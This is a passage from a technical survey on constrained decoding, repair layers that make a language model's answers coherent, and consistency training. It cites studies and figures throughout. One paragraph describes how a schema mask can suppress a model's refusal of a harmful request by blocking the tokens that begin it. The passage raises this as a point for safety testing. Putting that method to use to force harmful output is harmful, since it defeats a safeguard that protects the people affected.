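The valid outputs have a total probability of 0.099, and outputs that start with B account for 0.09 of it, or about 91 percent. Masking picks A 90 percent of the time because both starts are allowed. The feasible mass is 1 at that step, so it doesn't reveal the problem. It falls to 0.01 only after A is chosen, when the decoder can no longer change the start and must force an ending to which the model assigned a very low probability.

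The total KL divergence is 4.16 for masking and 2.31 for true conditioning. No method can avoid the 2.31 included in masking's sum of negative logarithms, because restricting the model to valid outputs always changes its distribution unless every output was already valid. The other 1.84 comes from masking one step at a time.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces the effect to masks that check only whether the text so far fits the grammar. The effect can occur even in a model without odd preferences. Suppose a model writes five random bits, and the grammar allows only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. There are 17 valid strings, all equally likely, so 00000 should appear once in 17 outputs. Masking produces it about half the time, because the first bit is 0 half the time, and 00000 is then the only valid string left.

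*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure in code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, starts writing a function to compute the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44 percent to `matrix_rank`, a name that this version no longer accepts, 19.21 percent to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20 percent to `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation. Masking makes `matrix_power` the most likely output, at 57.70 percent. The decoder allows "matrix" because several valid names begin that way. It then blocks "rank", which has 99.59 percent of the probability at that point, and "power" gets most of what remains.

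The mask ensures that the function name is valid, but the calculation is wrong, and the programmer doesn't see the error message about a missing function that would probably have appeared without the mask.

### Corrections and their costs

The missing quantity is the chance that a given beginning will lead to a valid output if the model continues freely. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this "expected future grammaticality". Multiplying each token's probability by this chance, and then rescaling, gives the correct distribution:

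$$q^*(z\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi(z\mid h)\,\times\,P(\text{valid output}\mid h, z).$$

In the example with two starts, the products are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 0.9, which give the correct shares of 9 and 91 percent. Masking in effect uses a chance of 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact only when this chance is the same for all allowed tokens.

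They also prove that computing the chance exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. For small sets of outputs, they could compute it exactly and measure the error using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. On JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance between masking and true conditioning ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for the language model Qwen3-8B.

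The simplest correct method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. With the two starts above, it needs about ten attempts per valid output. Nie and colleagues estimated that on one task with balanced brackets, Qwen3-8B produced a valid output about once in ten million attempts. An alternative is to look one token further ahead, which took less than half a millisecond per step. In one test with brackets, this reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359, but it made results worse for some JSON formats.

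Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses earlier samples to estimate the chance that a given beginning will lead to a valid output. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every beginning can lead to one. Each time it reaches a dead end, it subtracts the lost probability from its estimates for the beginnings that led there. The estimates improve with repeated sampling for the same prompt, so the method helps little if the user needs only one answer.

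AdapTrack makes the correction during generation. When the parser blocks "rank", the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. The decoder therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise goes back and chooses another start. On 37 small formal-language and parsing problems, its outputs were on average closer to the model's own distribution than those of masking or ASAp, and ASAp did no better than masking.

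The correction also improved accuracy. One test used 419 functions that a newer version of the TensorFlow library keeps only under a longer name. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right name in 7 percent of cases without a mask, 18 percent with one, and 55 percent with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code, the figures were 22, 36 and 49 percent. AdapTrack needed about 60 percent more model calls than masking in the TensorFlow test, and about 20 percent more in an easier version where the old names were valid.

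Another option is to train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this without example answers. It rewards an output when a frozen copy of the model assigns it high probability given the input and could reconstruct the input from it. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this method scored 9.8 points higher on average than masking alone and required no extra computation per answer after training.

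A decoder that follows the model's distribution exactly also reproduces the model's mistakes. If the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer that satisfies the constraint than to the right one, exact conditioning will select the wrong answer more often.

### Valid records, wrong answers

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested how having to follow a schema affects small models' answers. Three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each attempted 1,000 problems from five families, including arithmetic, logic and object tracking. In one condition the models were prompted for JSON, while in another the decoder enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

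| Share of outputs | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct, whether valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A developer who monitored only validity would see a large improvement and miss that the share of answers that were both correct and usable by software fell slightly. Outputs that a parser would have rejected became wrong answers that it accepts. One of the three models, SmolLM2, got more answers right under the schema because it was bad at writing JSON without one.

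Ray also asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without schema enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries, only the duration was wrong. One request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 71.4 percent right with a plain prompt, 71.2 percent when the prompt described a JSON schema, and 43.6 percent when the decoder also enforced it. The other five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

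One remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then apply the mask while it rewrites the draft as JSON. With a finished solution in its context, the model gives more probability to tokens that fit the required format. This share of probability, called the feasible mass, rose on average from 0.46 to 0.82 for the smallest model. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent, counting only answers that were both correct and valid. The extra step added about 13 percent to the running time of the 7-billion-parameter model.

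With the same total number of tokens, drafting still did better on all three models tested, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. On the smallest model, the results were 15.8 percent with drafting and 6.4 percent without. But the second step mostly copies the draft, since in four models it preserved between 73 and 84 percent of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3 percent of wrong ones.

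In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about masks. They tested open models from four families with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and required format the same. On school mathematics problems in JSON, all nine models did better with the mask. Llama3-8B rose from 42.1 to 71.8 percent, and Gemma2-9B from 0 to 86.7 percent.

They also distinguished masks that enforce only a format from masks that use knowledge about the answer. In one task, Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before giving its answer in JSON. A format mask left its accuracy at 53.6 percent, while a mask that also required exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 percent. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the stricter mask turned this into the correct "oyaa". But the 29 percent of Llama3-8B's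 answers that were still wrong now have four letters too, so a length check can no longer find any of them.

### How scoring explains the disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, when the prompt and any earlier reasoning are fixed, masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, because it divides that probability by feasible masses that are at most 1. The proof requires that the grammar allow the correct answer in the form the scorer accepts. Masking reduces the probability of a correct answer in any other form to zero. Whether masking appears to help therefore depends on whether the comparison counts the unmasked model's correct answers when they are in the wrong format.

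Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did give such credit. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Setting the four studies side by side, with Reddy and colleagues' results for the competition problems, shows how much the scoring matters:

| Study | What counted as correct | Change due to masking, in points |
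|---|---|---|
| Ray | Any correct answer | −8.7 |
| Ray | Correct and valid | −1.0 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Any correct answer | −9.4 to −27.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Correct and valid | −0.4 to +3.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Any correct answer | −1.6 on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Correct and in the exact format | +0.4 to +86.7 |

Under the strict rule, Nguyen and colleagues count correct JSON as a failure if the model wraps it in the code markers that chat models often add, although a line of ordinary code could remove them. Without the mask, only 0.2 percent of Gemma2-9B's outputs passed the format check, which accounts for its score of 0. In this case, the mask helps developers whose software cannot handle the markers and does almost nothing for others.

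Reddy and colleagues blame the mask and Lee and colleagues the prompt, probably because their models differed in how well they followed instructions. The scoring rule does not explain the disagreement, since both credited answers in any format. In Reddy and colleagues' main results, a 7-billion-parameter model with a prompt describing the format gave answers that were both correct and valid only 40.4 percent of the time, while 71.2 percent were correct in any form. The model apparently often ignored the format and solved the problem in ordinary text, so the format was not imposed until the mask was applied. When a model does follow the instruction, the prompt already imposes the format, and the mask changes little.

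Ray's calendar result needs another explanation. All 200 outputs were already valid without the mask, so according to the proof, adding the mask and changing nothing else would almost certainly not have caused a loss of 43.5 points. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or the order of fields. The prompt or software may also have differed. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two programs for running models, and recommends testing on the software the developer will use.

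Reddy and colleagues found that on symbolic mathematics problems, masking scored lower than prompting for four of six models, even under the strict rule. But their materials contain a mismatch of this kind, since the published prompt asks for one pair of markers around the answer and the published grammar requires a different pair.

The effect also depends on the model's capability. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or nothing when asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that the same format instructions can be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. But one commercial model that Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the service enforced XML, another structured format, though it gained 2.2 when the service enforced JSON. None of these studies tested the largest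 commercial models, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### What a schema can conceal

The proof's main assumption, that the grammar allows the correct answer, fails when the correct answer is "unknown". Ray's calendar schema requires a duration and accepts only whole numbers of at least 1. If a user asks for a meeting without giving a length, any valid entry must contain an invented number. Suppose the model would write "not stated" with a probability of 0.9, "30" with 0.06, and other numbers with a total of 0.04. The mask rules out "not stated" and raises the probability of "30" from 0.06 to 0.6, and the calendar shows a 30-minute meeting although the user never gave a length. Adding "unknown" to the permitted values fixes this if the model uses it.

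Constrained decoding can suppress a refusal by masking the tokens that would begin it. Suppose a model would begin its reply to a harmful request with "I can't" 98 percent of the time and with an opening bracket 2 percent of the time. If the schema allows only the bracket, every reply begins with it. The model can still refuse inside a field that accepts free text, but not in one that accepts only numbers or a fixed list of choices. A safety test that measured refusals in ordinary conversation would therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves with a schema. Testers need to repeat the test with the schema in place, and developers need to include a permitted way to refuse.

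In both cases, the feasible mass is low at the step where the mask changes the answer, but an ordinary parser can't detect this because it receives only the finished text. Reddy and colleagues give an example in which the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 under a schema that allowed only the final answer. The constrained output was 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. The feasible mass was near zero for the first tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout, but the output was valid JSON and showed no sign of this.

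Recording the feasible mass at every step would reveal such cases, but the mass also falls when the model would merely have written "The answer is" before a correct number. On the competition problems, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the total log feasible mass and correctness. But using this total to choose among five drafts did worse than taking the most common answer, by 3.0 points for one model and 4.2 for another. A useful record would therefore separate the steps that fill in an answer from those that only produce brackets and field names, and would include the token the model would have chosen at each blocked step.

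### Guarantees of form and guarantees of meaning

A JSON grammar guarantees that brackets and quotation marks match. A schema can also require a duration to be a whole number. Neither ensures that the number fits the request. Similarly, a grammar can ensure that every citation names a real document, but not that the document supports the claim.

Computer code is the strongest case for going beyond grammar, because software can check part of a program's meaning. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as number or text, and an operation on the wrong type is an error. An ordinary grammar cannot catch these errors, because whether a line is valid depends on the variables and types defined in earlier lines. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a decoder that applies type rules to unfinished programs in TypeScript, a widely used language.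 The decoder more than halved the number of programs that failed to compile and consistently increased the number that worked as intended.

Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, extended the guarantee to running programs. Their parser tracks which variables exist at each point and their types. Where the program needs text, for example, the parser allows only text and the variables and functions that can produce it. The decoder can still generate every program that satisfies the rules. The researchers prove that, with further restrictions on the language and available functions, the programs also finish and run without errors. They used the method to generate new abilities for characters in a video game, where no programmer would check the code before it ran.

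Such guarantees depend on the accuracy of the software that checks the rules. *AdapTrack* tests type constraints on two sets of programming problems. On one set, the mask lowered the share of problems that the model StarCoder2 solved at the first attempt from 56.7 to 52.1 percent. The decoder always took the most probable allowed token, so the mask would not have changed a correct program that the checker accepted. *AdapTrack* therefore attributes the loss to limitations of the checker.

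Even a perfect checker enforces only the rules someone has written down. A healing spell that subtracts health uses the right types, calls functions that exist and runs without errors. Finding the mistake requires testing what the spell does to the character's health.

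## Layers that repair incoherent answers

Normalisation and constrained decoding act within a single answer. A repair layer acts later, on the answers to several questions, so it can also remove contradictions between answers the model gave separately. It does not change the model, but it needs the raw answers, a list of the logical relations between them, and a method for deciding which answers to change.

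### The nearest coherent forecast

For probabilities, the standard method is projection, which replaces the raw forecast with the closest coherent one. "Closest" usually means having the smallest sum of squared changes. In the earlier example of 0.7 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation, the projection is 0.55 and 0.45. If the statement is true, the squared error falls from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. If it is false, the error falls from 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 to 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605. The error falls by 0.045 in both cases, so the forecast can be improved before the outcome is known.

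De Finetti proved that this repair lowers the squared error of every incoherent forecast, whichever outcome occurs. The two answers can be plotted as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The shortest path from the raw forecast to the line meets it at a right angle, so the raw forecast, the repaired forecast and either outcome form a right-angled triangle. The summed squared error is the squared distance to the outcome. By Pythagoras's theorem, the repair therefore reduces it by the squared length of the path, which in this example is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

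With more questions, the coherent forecasts form the convex solid described earlier, and the possible outcomes are its corners. Let $p$ be the raw forecast, $p^*$ the nearest coherent one and $v$ any possible outcome. Then

$$\|v-p^*\|^2\;\le\;\|v-p\|^2-\|p-p^*\|^2.$$

The angle at $p^*$ is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from $p^*$ towards $v$ would stay inside the solid and come closer to $p$, so $p^*$ would not be the nearest point. The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared size of the repair.

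*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the difference with a forecaster who gives event E a probability of 0.95 and event F a probability of 0.55, even though E cannot happen without F. Projection changes both probabilities to 0.75, so the squared size of the repair is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

| What happens | Raw error | Repaired error | Improvement |
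|---|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only F | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Predd and colleagues extended the theorem from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they hold. Under squared error, someone who holds 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Each proper rule has its own measure of distance, and projecting an incoherent forecast with that measure lowers the total penalty in every outcome. No change to a coherent forecast can do this. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker condition is sufficient.

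Dividing by the total, the repair softmax users know best, has no such guarantee. It turns probabilities of 0.9 for a statement and 0.02 for its negation into about 0.98 and 0.02. If the statement is false, the summed squared error rises from 1.77 to 1.91. Projection gives 0.94 and 0.06, which lowers the error slightly.

### What the Brier guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the total error over all the repaired answers, so a user who needs only one of them may get a worse answer than without the repair. If the repair changes the probabilities of a statement and its negation from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45, and the statement is true, the squared error on the statement rises from 0.09 to 0.2025, while the error on its negation falls from 0.36 to 0.2025.

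The guaranteed gain is also small when the residual is small. For a statement and its negation, the guaranteed gain is half the square of the residual. It is about 0.002 in total for a pair with a residual of 0.064, the average for Jev, and about 0.043 for a pair with a residual of 0.293, the average for Qwen's first-token method.

Many raw forecasts lead to the same repaired one. The pair 0.55 and 0.45 could come from 0.7 and 0.6, from 0.95 and 0.85, from 0.15 and 0.05, or from a raw forecast that was already 0.55 and 0.45. Someone who sees only the repaired pair can't tell these cases apart. The software has to compute the size of the change anyway, so reporting it takes almost no extra work.

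The theorem also assumes that the relations supplied to the layer are correct. Suppose a model gives two candidates in an election probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, which is coherent because other candidates are running. A developer who has forgotten the others sets the layer to require that one of these two wins, so the layer raises the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. If a third candidate wins, the repair has increased the summed squared error for the two forecasts from 0.13 to 0.505.

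Even when the relations are correct, the calculation can require a lot of computation. Twenty unrelated yes/no events have more than a million combinations of outcomes, and a layer that handles arbitrary questions about those events may have to consider every combination.

### Belief stores and constraint solvers

When the answers are "yes" or "no" instead of probabilities, a repair layer has to reverse some of them. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system of this kind around Macaw, a question-answering model. It works in four steps:

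1. The model answers a yes/no question and gives a confidence.
2. The system stores the answer as a "belief", a sentence with a truth value and a weight.
3. The system looks up rules that connect the sentences, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each rule has a weight too.
4. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver chooses truth values for all the sentences. It adds up the weights of the broken rules and the reversed answers, and finds the choice with the lowest total.

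Suppose the model outputs that a poodle is a dog, with weight 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with weight 0.6. The rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule and incurs a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer incurs a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second incurs a penalty of 0.6. The solver chooses the smallest penalty, so it changes the second answer to "a poodle has a tail".

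This method can still leave contradictions, because a solver will break a rule when doing so gives the lowest total penalty. After 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, about 95 percent of the applicable rules held. The F1 score rose from 69.3 to 85.8. This measure of accuracy combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true facts that get a "yes".

The improvement depended on the kind of error the model made. Macaw said "yes" to about 98 percent of true statements, but only about 54 percent of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules such as "nothing is both a fish and a bird" are well suited to removing false "yes" answers. The test also favoured the solver. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the rest from the same rules the solver enforces, so an answer that obeyed the rules was more likely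 to count as correct.

Several weak rules can together override a correct answer. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice. Each of these facts weakly supported "cat", and together they outweighed a strong rule against it. This change made the store more consistent but less accurate. The weak rules infer an animal from its properties. Kassner and colleagues had added them because the solver could otherwise satisfy every "if X is a dog" rule by denying that anything is a dog.

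Stored errors can also spread to new answers. In another version, the system reminded the model of earlier answers before asking a new question, which usually helped. But after the false reminder "a poodle is not a mammal", the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog. Corrections spread too. When a person fixed the stored errors, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions, final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the fixes.

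Hand-written rules limit such a system to the subjects they cover. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, instead used a second model to estimate the relations between answers. Their system, ConCoRD, collects several candidate answers to each question, and the second model predicts whether pairs of answers contradict or entail each other. ConCoRD then scores each combination by multiplying the odds of the chosen answers. For each relation the combination breaks, it also multiplies the score by one minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

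In one of the paper's examples, a model's top answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul for Afghanistan, and 0.9 to Tbilisi for Georgia. The odds of these answers are 1.5, 0.67 and 9, respectively. If the second model assigns a 90 percent probability to the claim that Tbilisi cannot be both capitals, choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores 0.67 × 9 ≈ 6, so the system changes the first answer to Kabul.

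Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on a version of the BeliefBank questions and compared it with the same solver using the dataset's own rules. These are the results for the smaller of two models:

| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Relations estimated by the second model | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| The dataset's own rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |

The dataset's rules gave the most consistent answers, but the estimated relations gave the most accurate ones, so a developer who chose between them by consistency would have picked the less accurate system.

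ConCoRD may require the second model to judge every ordered pair of answers, and a hundred answers form 9,900 such pairs. The developers also need some questions with known answers to set how much weight the solver gives each model. The best setting varied from task to task, so a system tuned on one subject may reverse too many or too few answers on another.

REFLEX, a 2023 system from the BeliefBank researchers and others, took its rules from the language model itself. It asked the model for reasons for and against each candidate answer, then for reasons behind those reasons, and passed the resulting network to a solver. The answers became more consistent, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that much of BeliefBank's gain in accuracy came from the knowledge in its hand-checked rules rather than from consistency itself.

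### Layers that make rule-breaking impossible

Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, cannot break a rule, whereas a solver with finite weights can. Such a layer is the last part of a network that assigns several labels at once. It gives zero probability to every combination of labels that breaks a rule and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Because it applies the rules to whole combinations, it avoids the distortion that masking one token at a time can cause in a model's distribution.

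A wrong rule does more damage in a repair layer than in a solver, because no amount of evidence can override it. Suppose a developer has supplied the rule that all birds fly. Given a photograph of a penguin, the network treats the labels as independent and assigns 0.99 to "bird" and 0.02 to "flies".

| Combination | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, doesn't fly | 0.9702 | 0 |
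| Bird, flies | 0.0198 | 0.664 |
| Not a bird, flies | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| Not a bird, doesn't fly | 0.0098 | 0.329 |

The probability of the correct combination falls from 0.97 to 0, and the probability of "flies" rises from 0.02 to 0.67. The output obeys the rule, and the only sign of trouble is the total before the division, 0.03. Developers can log this total, the feasible mass for the whole set of labels, for every input. A run of low values on similar inputs would suggest that the rule is wrong, the network is wrong about those inputs, or both.

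The guarantee also requires extra computation. The number of label combinations doubles with each added label, so the layer uses a compact representation of the rules called a circuit. Some sets of rules have small circuits, but for others the circuit grows exponentially. Someone must also write the rules as logical formulas over a fixed list of labels, which is much easier for a taxonomy of animals than for open-ended text.

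### ArbitrageForecaster

Forecasting questions rarely come with a list of related questions, so a repair layer has to create them. ArbitrageForecaster, a system introduced in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), writes one or more questions related to the original, such as its negation or a paraphrase, and asks the language model each one separately. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would guarantee a trader the largest profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

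The trader deals with a simulated market that pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. Raising the price of an event from 0.4 to 0.5 earns log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22, if the event occurs. If the model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the negation implies 0.4 for the statement, and the best coherent price is

$$p=\frac{\sqrt{0.7\times0.4}}{\sqrt{0.7\times0.4}+\sqrt{0.3\times0.6}}\approx0.555.$$

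This price guarantees a profit of about 0.095. For a statement and its negation, the calculation is the same as projection under the logarithmic score, so the result is very close to the 0.55 that squared error gives.

The system can still contradict itself on the relation it repairs. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If a user asks the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. If the user asks the paraphrase, the system writes a new paraphrase, combines 0.6 and 0.7, and returns about 0.65. The two questions mean the same thing, but they get different results because the system combined each answer with the answer to a different paraphrase. Negation causes less trouble because the negation of a negation is usually close to the original question.

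Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces the disagreement. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, the available profit shrinks to zero. But repairing all ten relations in their study takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and the number of calls multiplies with each round. They estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500, so they tested only a few relations.

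Here are the results on questions drawn from news articles, with no repair and after four rounds of three kinds of repair. Lower numbers are better. Under the "expected evidence" rule, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probability if a second event happens and its probability if the second event doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is. The conditional check compares the probability of "P and Q" with the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

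| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected-evidence check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

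Each repair improved results on the check it targeted, but repairing negation more than doubled the average violation on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it doesn't target, even though the more consistent forecasters in their comparison tended to be more accurate.

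These results don't contradict the projection theorem, which concerns the total score over a fixed set of questions that the layer repairs together. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one answer from each set. If the model answers the original questions better than the negations that the system writes, combining the two makes the original answers worse, even though the total score over each pair improves. That would explain the higher Brier score after negation repair.

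Repairing one relation can also break another. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to P, 0.5 to Q given P, and 0.25 to "P and Q". These three answers are coherent, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The model also gives 0.5 to the negation of each. Repairing negation leaves the first two answers unchanged but moves "P and Q" from 0.25 to about 0.37, so the three answers are no longer coherent. Repairing all six answers at once would avoid this, but only for those six.

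The expected-evidence repair did better, lowering the average violation on all ten checks and improving the Brier score, though most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. It asks the model about new events, so it may improve forecasts by bringing in considerations the model would otherwise have missed. To test this, Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model that simply thinks about the same related questions before answering.

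### Weighting forecasters by their incoherence

Researchers who combine human forecasts also use projection, but they keep track of how large each correction was. Someone whose answers needed a large correction may know less about the subject, so their repaired answers can count for less in the group's average. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) developed a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions, and tested it on real forecasts. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) both repaired and weighted people's answers. Using the two steps together improved on a simple average by up to 30 percent.

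Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics. For one topic, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, that one or the other was, and that Armstrong was not. The method worked best when it used only the rule that the first two probabilities must add up to the third.

Suppose one student answers those three questions with 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0, which obey the rule. A second answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which projection changes to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The distance $d$ between the second student's raw and repaired answers is $\sqrt{3\times0.1^2}$, or about 0.17. One common formula, from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, gives each person a weight of $e^{-\beta d}$, so a larger $\beta$ gives incoherent answers less weight. With $\beta = 10$, the first student gets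 a weight of 1 and the second about 0.18. The group's probability for Armstrong is then 0.82, compared with 0.65 if both repaired answers count equally.

The 30 percent figure combines the effects of the repair and the weights. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, separated the two by reanalysing the same data. They repaired every student's answers first, then compared weighted with unweighted averages in simulated groups. Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4 percent. The repaired answers were all coherent, so this gain came entirely from the residuals, and a system that discarded them after the repair would have lost it.

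Averaging the raw answers can lose the same information. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation, and another gives 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent. Repairing each forecast first and then averaging gives the same result. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that the order doesn't matter when the type of average matches the measure of distance used for repair, as ordinary averages match squared distance. But someone who averages first doesn't see that both forecasters contradicted themselves, and has no residuals to weight them by.

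The residual was most useful when coherence was hard to achieve. In half of the experiment, students saw related statements together. In the other half, they saw statements on all the other topics before returning to the same one. With the statements spread out, weighting improved more than 82 percent of simulated groups of two and every group of eleven. With the statements together, it improved more than 59 percent of groups of two, and only groups of 27 or more improved every time. Collins and colleagues suggest that students who knew the answer stayed coherent in both cases, while those who were guessing could make their numbers fit only when the statements were close together. This supports asking language models related questions in separate sessions, as Andrews and Sarkar did.

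A student's incoherence on other topics was much less informative. Weights based on it gave small, inconsistent improvements when the statements were spread out, and almost none when they were together. The residual seems to reflect a person's knowledge of a particular question more than their general forecasting skill. A developer using residuals this way should therefore measure them for each question instead of giving a model one overall score.

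The choice of relation matters too. Someone who doesn't know the answer may say 0.5 to everything, which passes any negation check. But it fails the rule about Armstrong and Aldrin, because the probabilities for the two men should add up to the probability that it was one or the other, and 0.5 plus 0.5 is 1, not 0.5. This may be part of why the rule worked so well.

Weighting can also give more influence to confident mistakes. A student who gives 1 to Aldrin, 0 to Armstrong and 1 to "either" is perfectly coherent and gets the highest weight. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, stronger weighting lowered the average error but also made it more likely that a group would do worse than its simple average, because such a student could dominate the result. The risk may be greater for a group of copies of one language model, since they are likely to make the same confident mistakes.

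## Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training changes the model itself, unlike a repair layer. The training targets usually come from the model's own outputs. If those outputs are good, training extends good behaviour to more situations, but it can also extend any faults in them.

### The objective and its variants

Africa and Mani write the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Bigl[d\bigl(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

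Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling a reply. The function $f_\theta$ picks out what should agree, such as the answer or the model's internal state, and $d$ measures the disagreement. The formula doesn't use correct answers, so a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets the lowest possible value, zero.

In some methods, the model answers each prompt several times and the developer uses a score to choose one answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples.

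Other methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a misleading cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) added activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model to process both prompts the same way internally.

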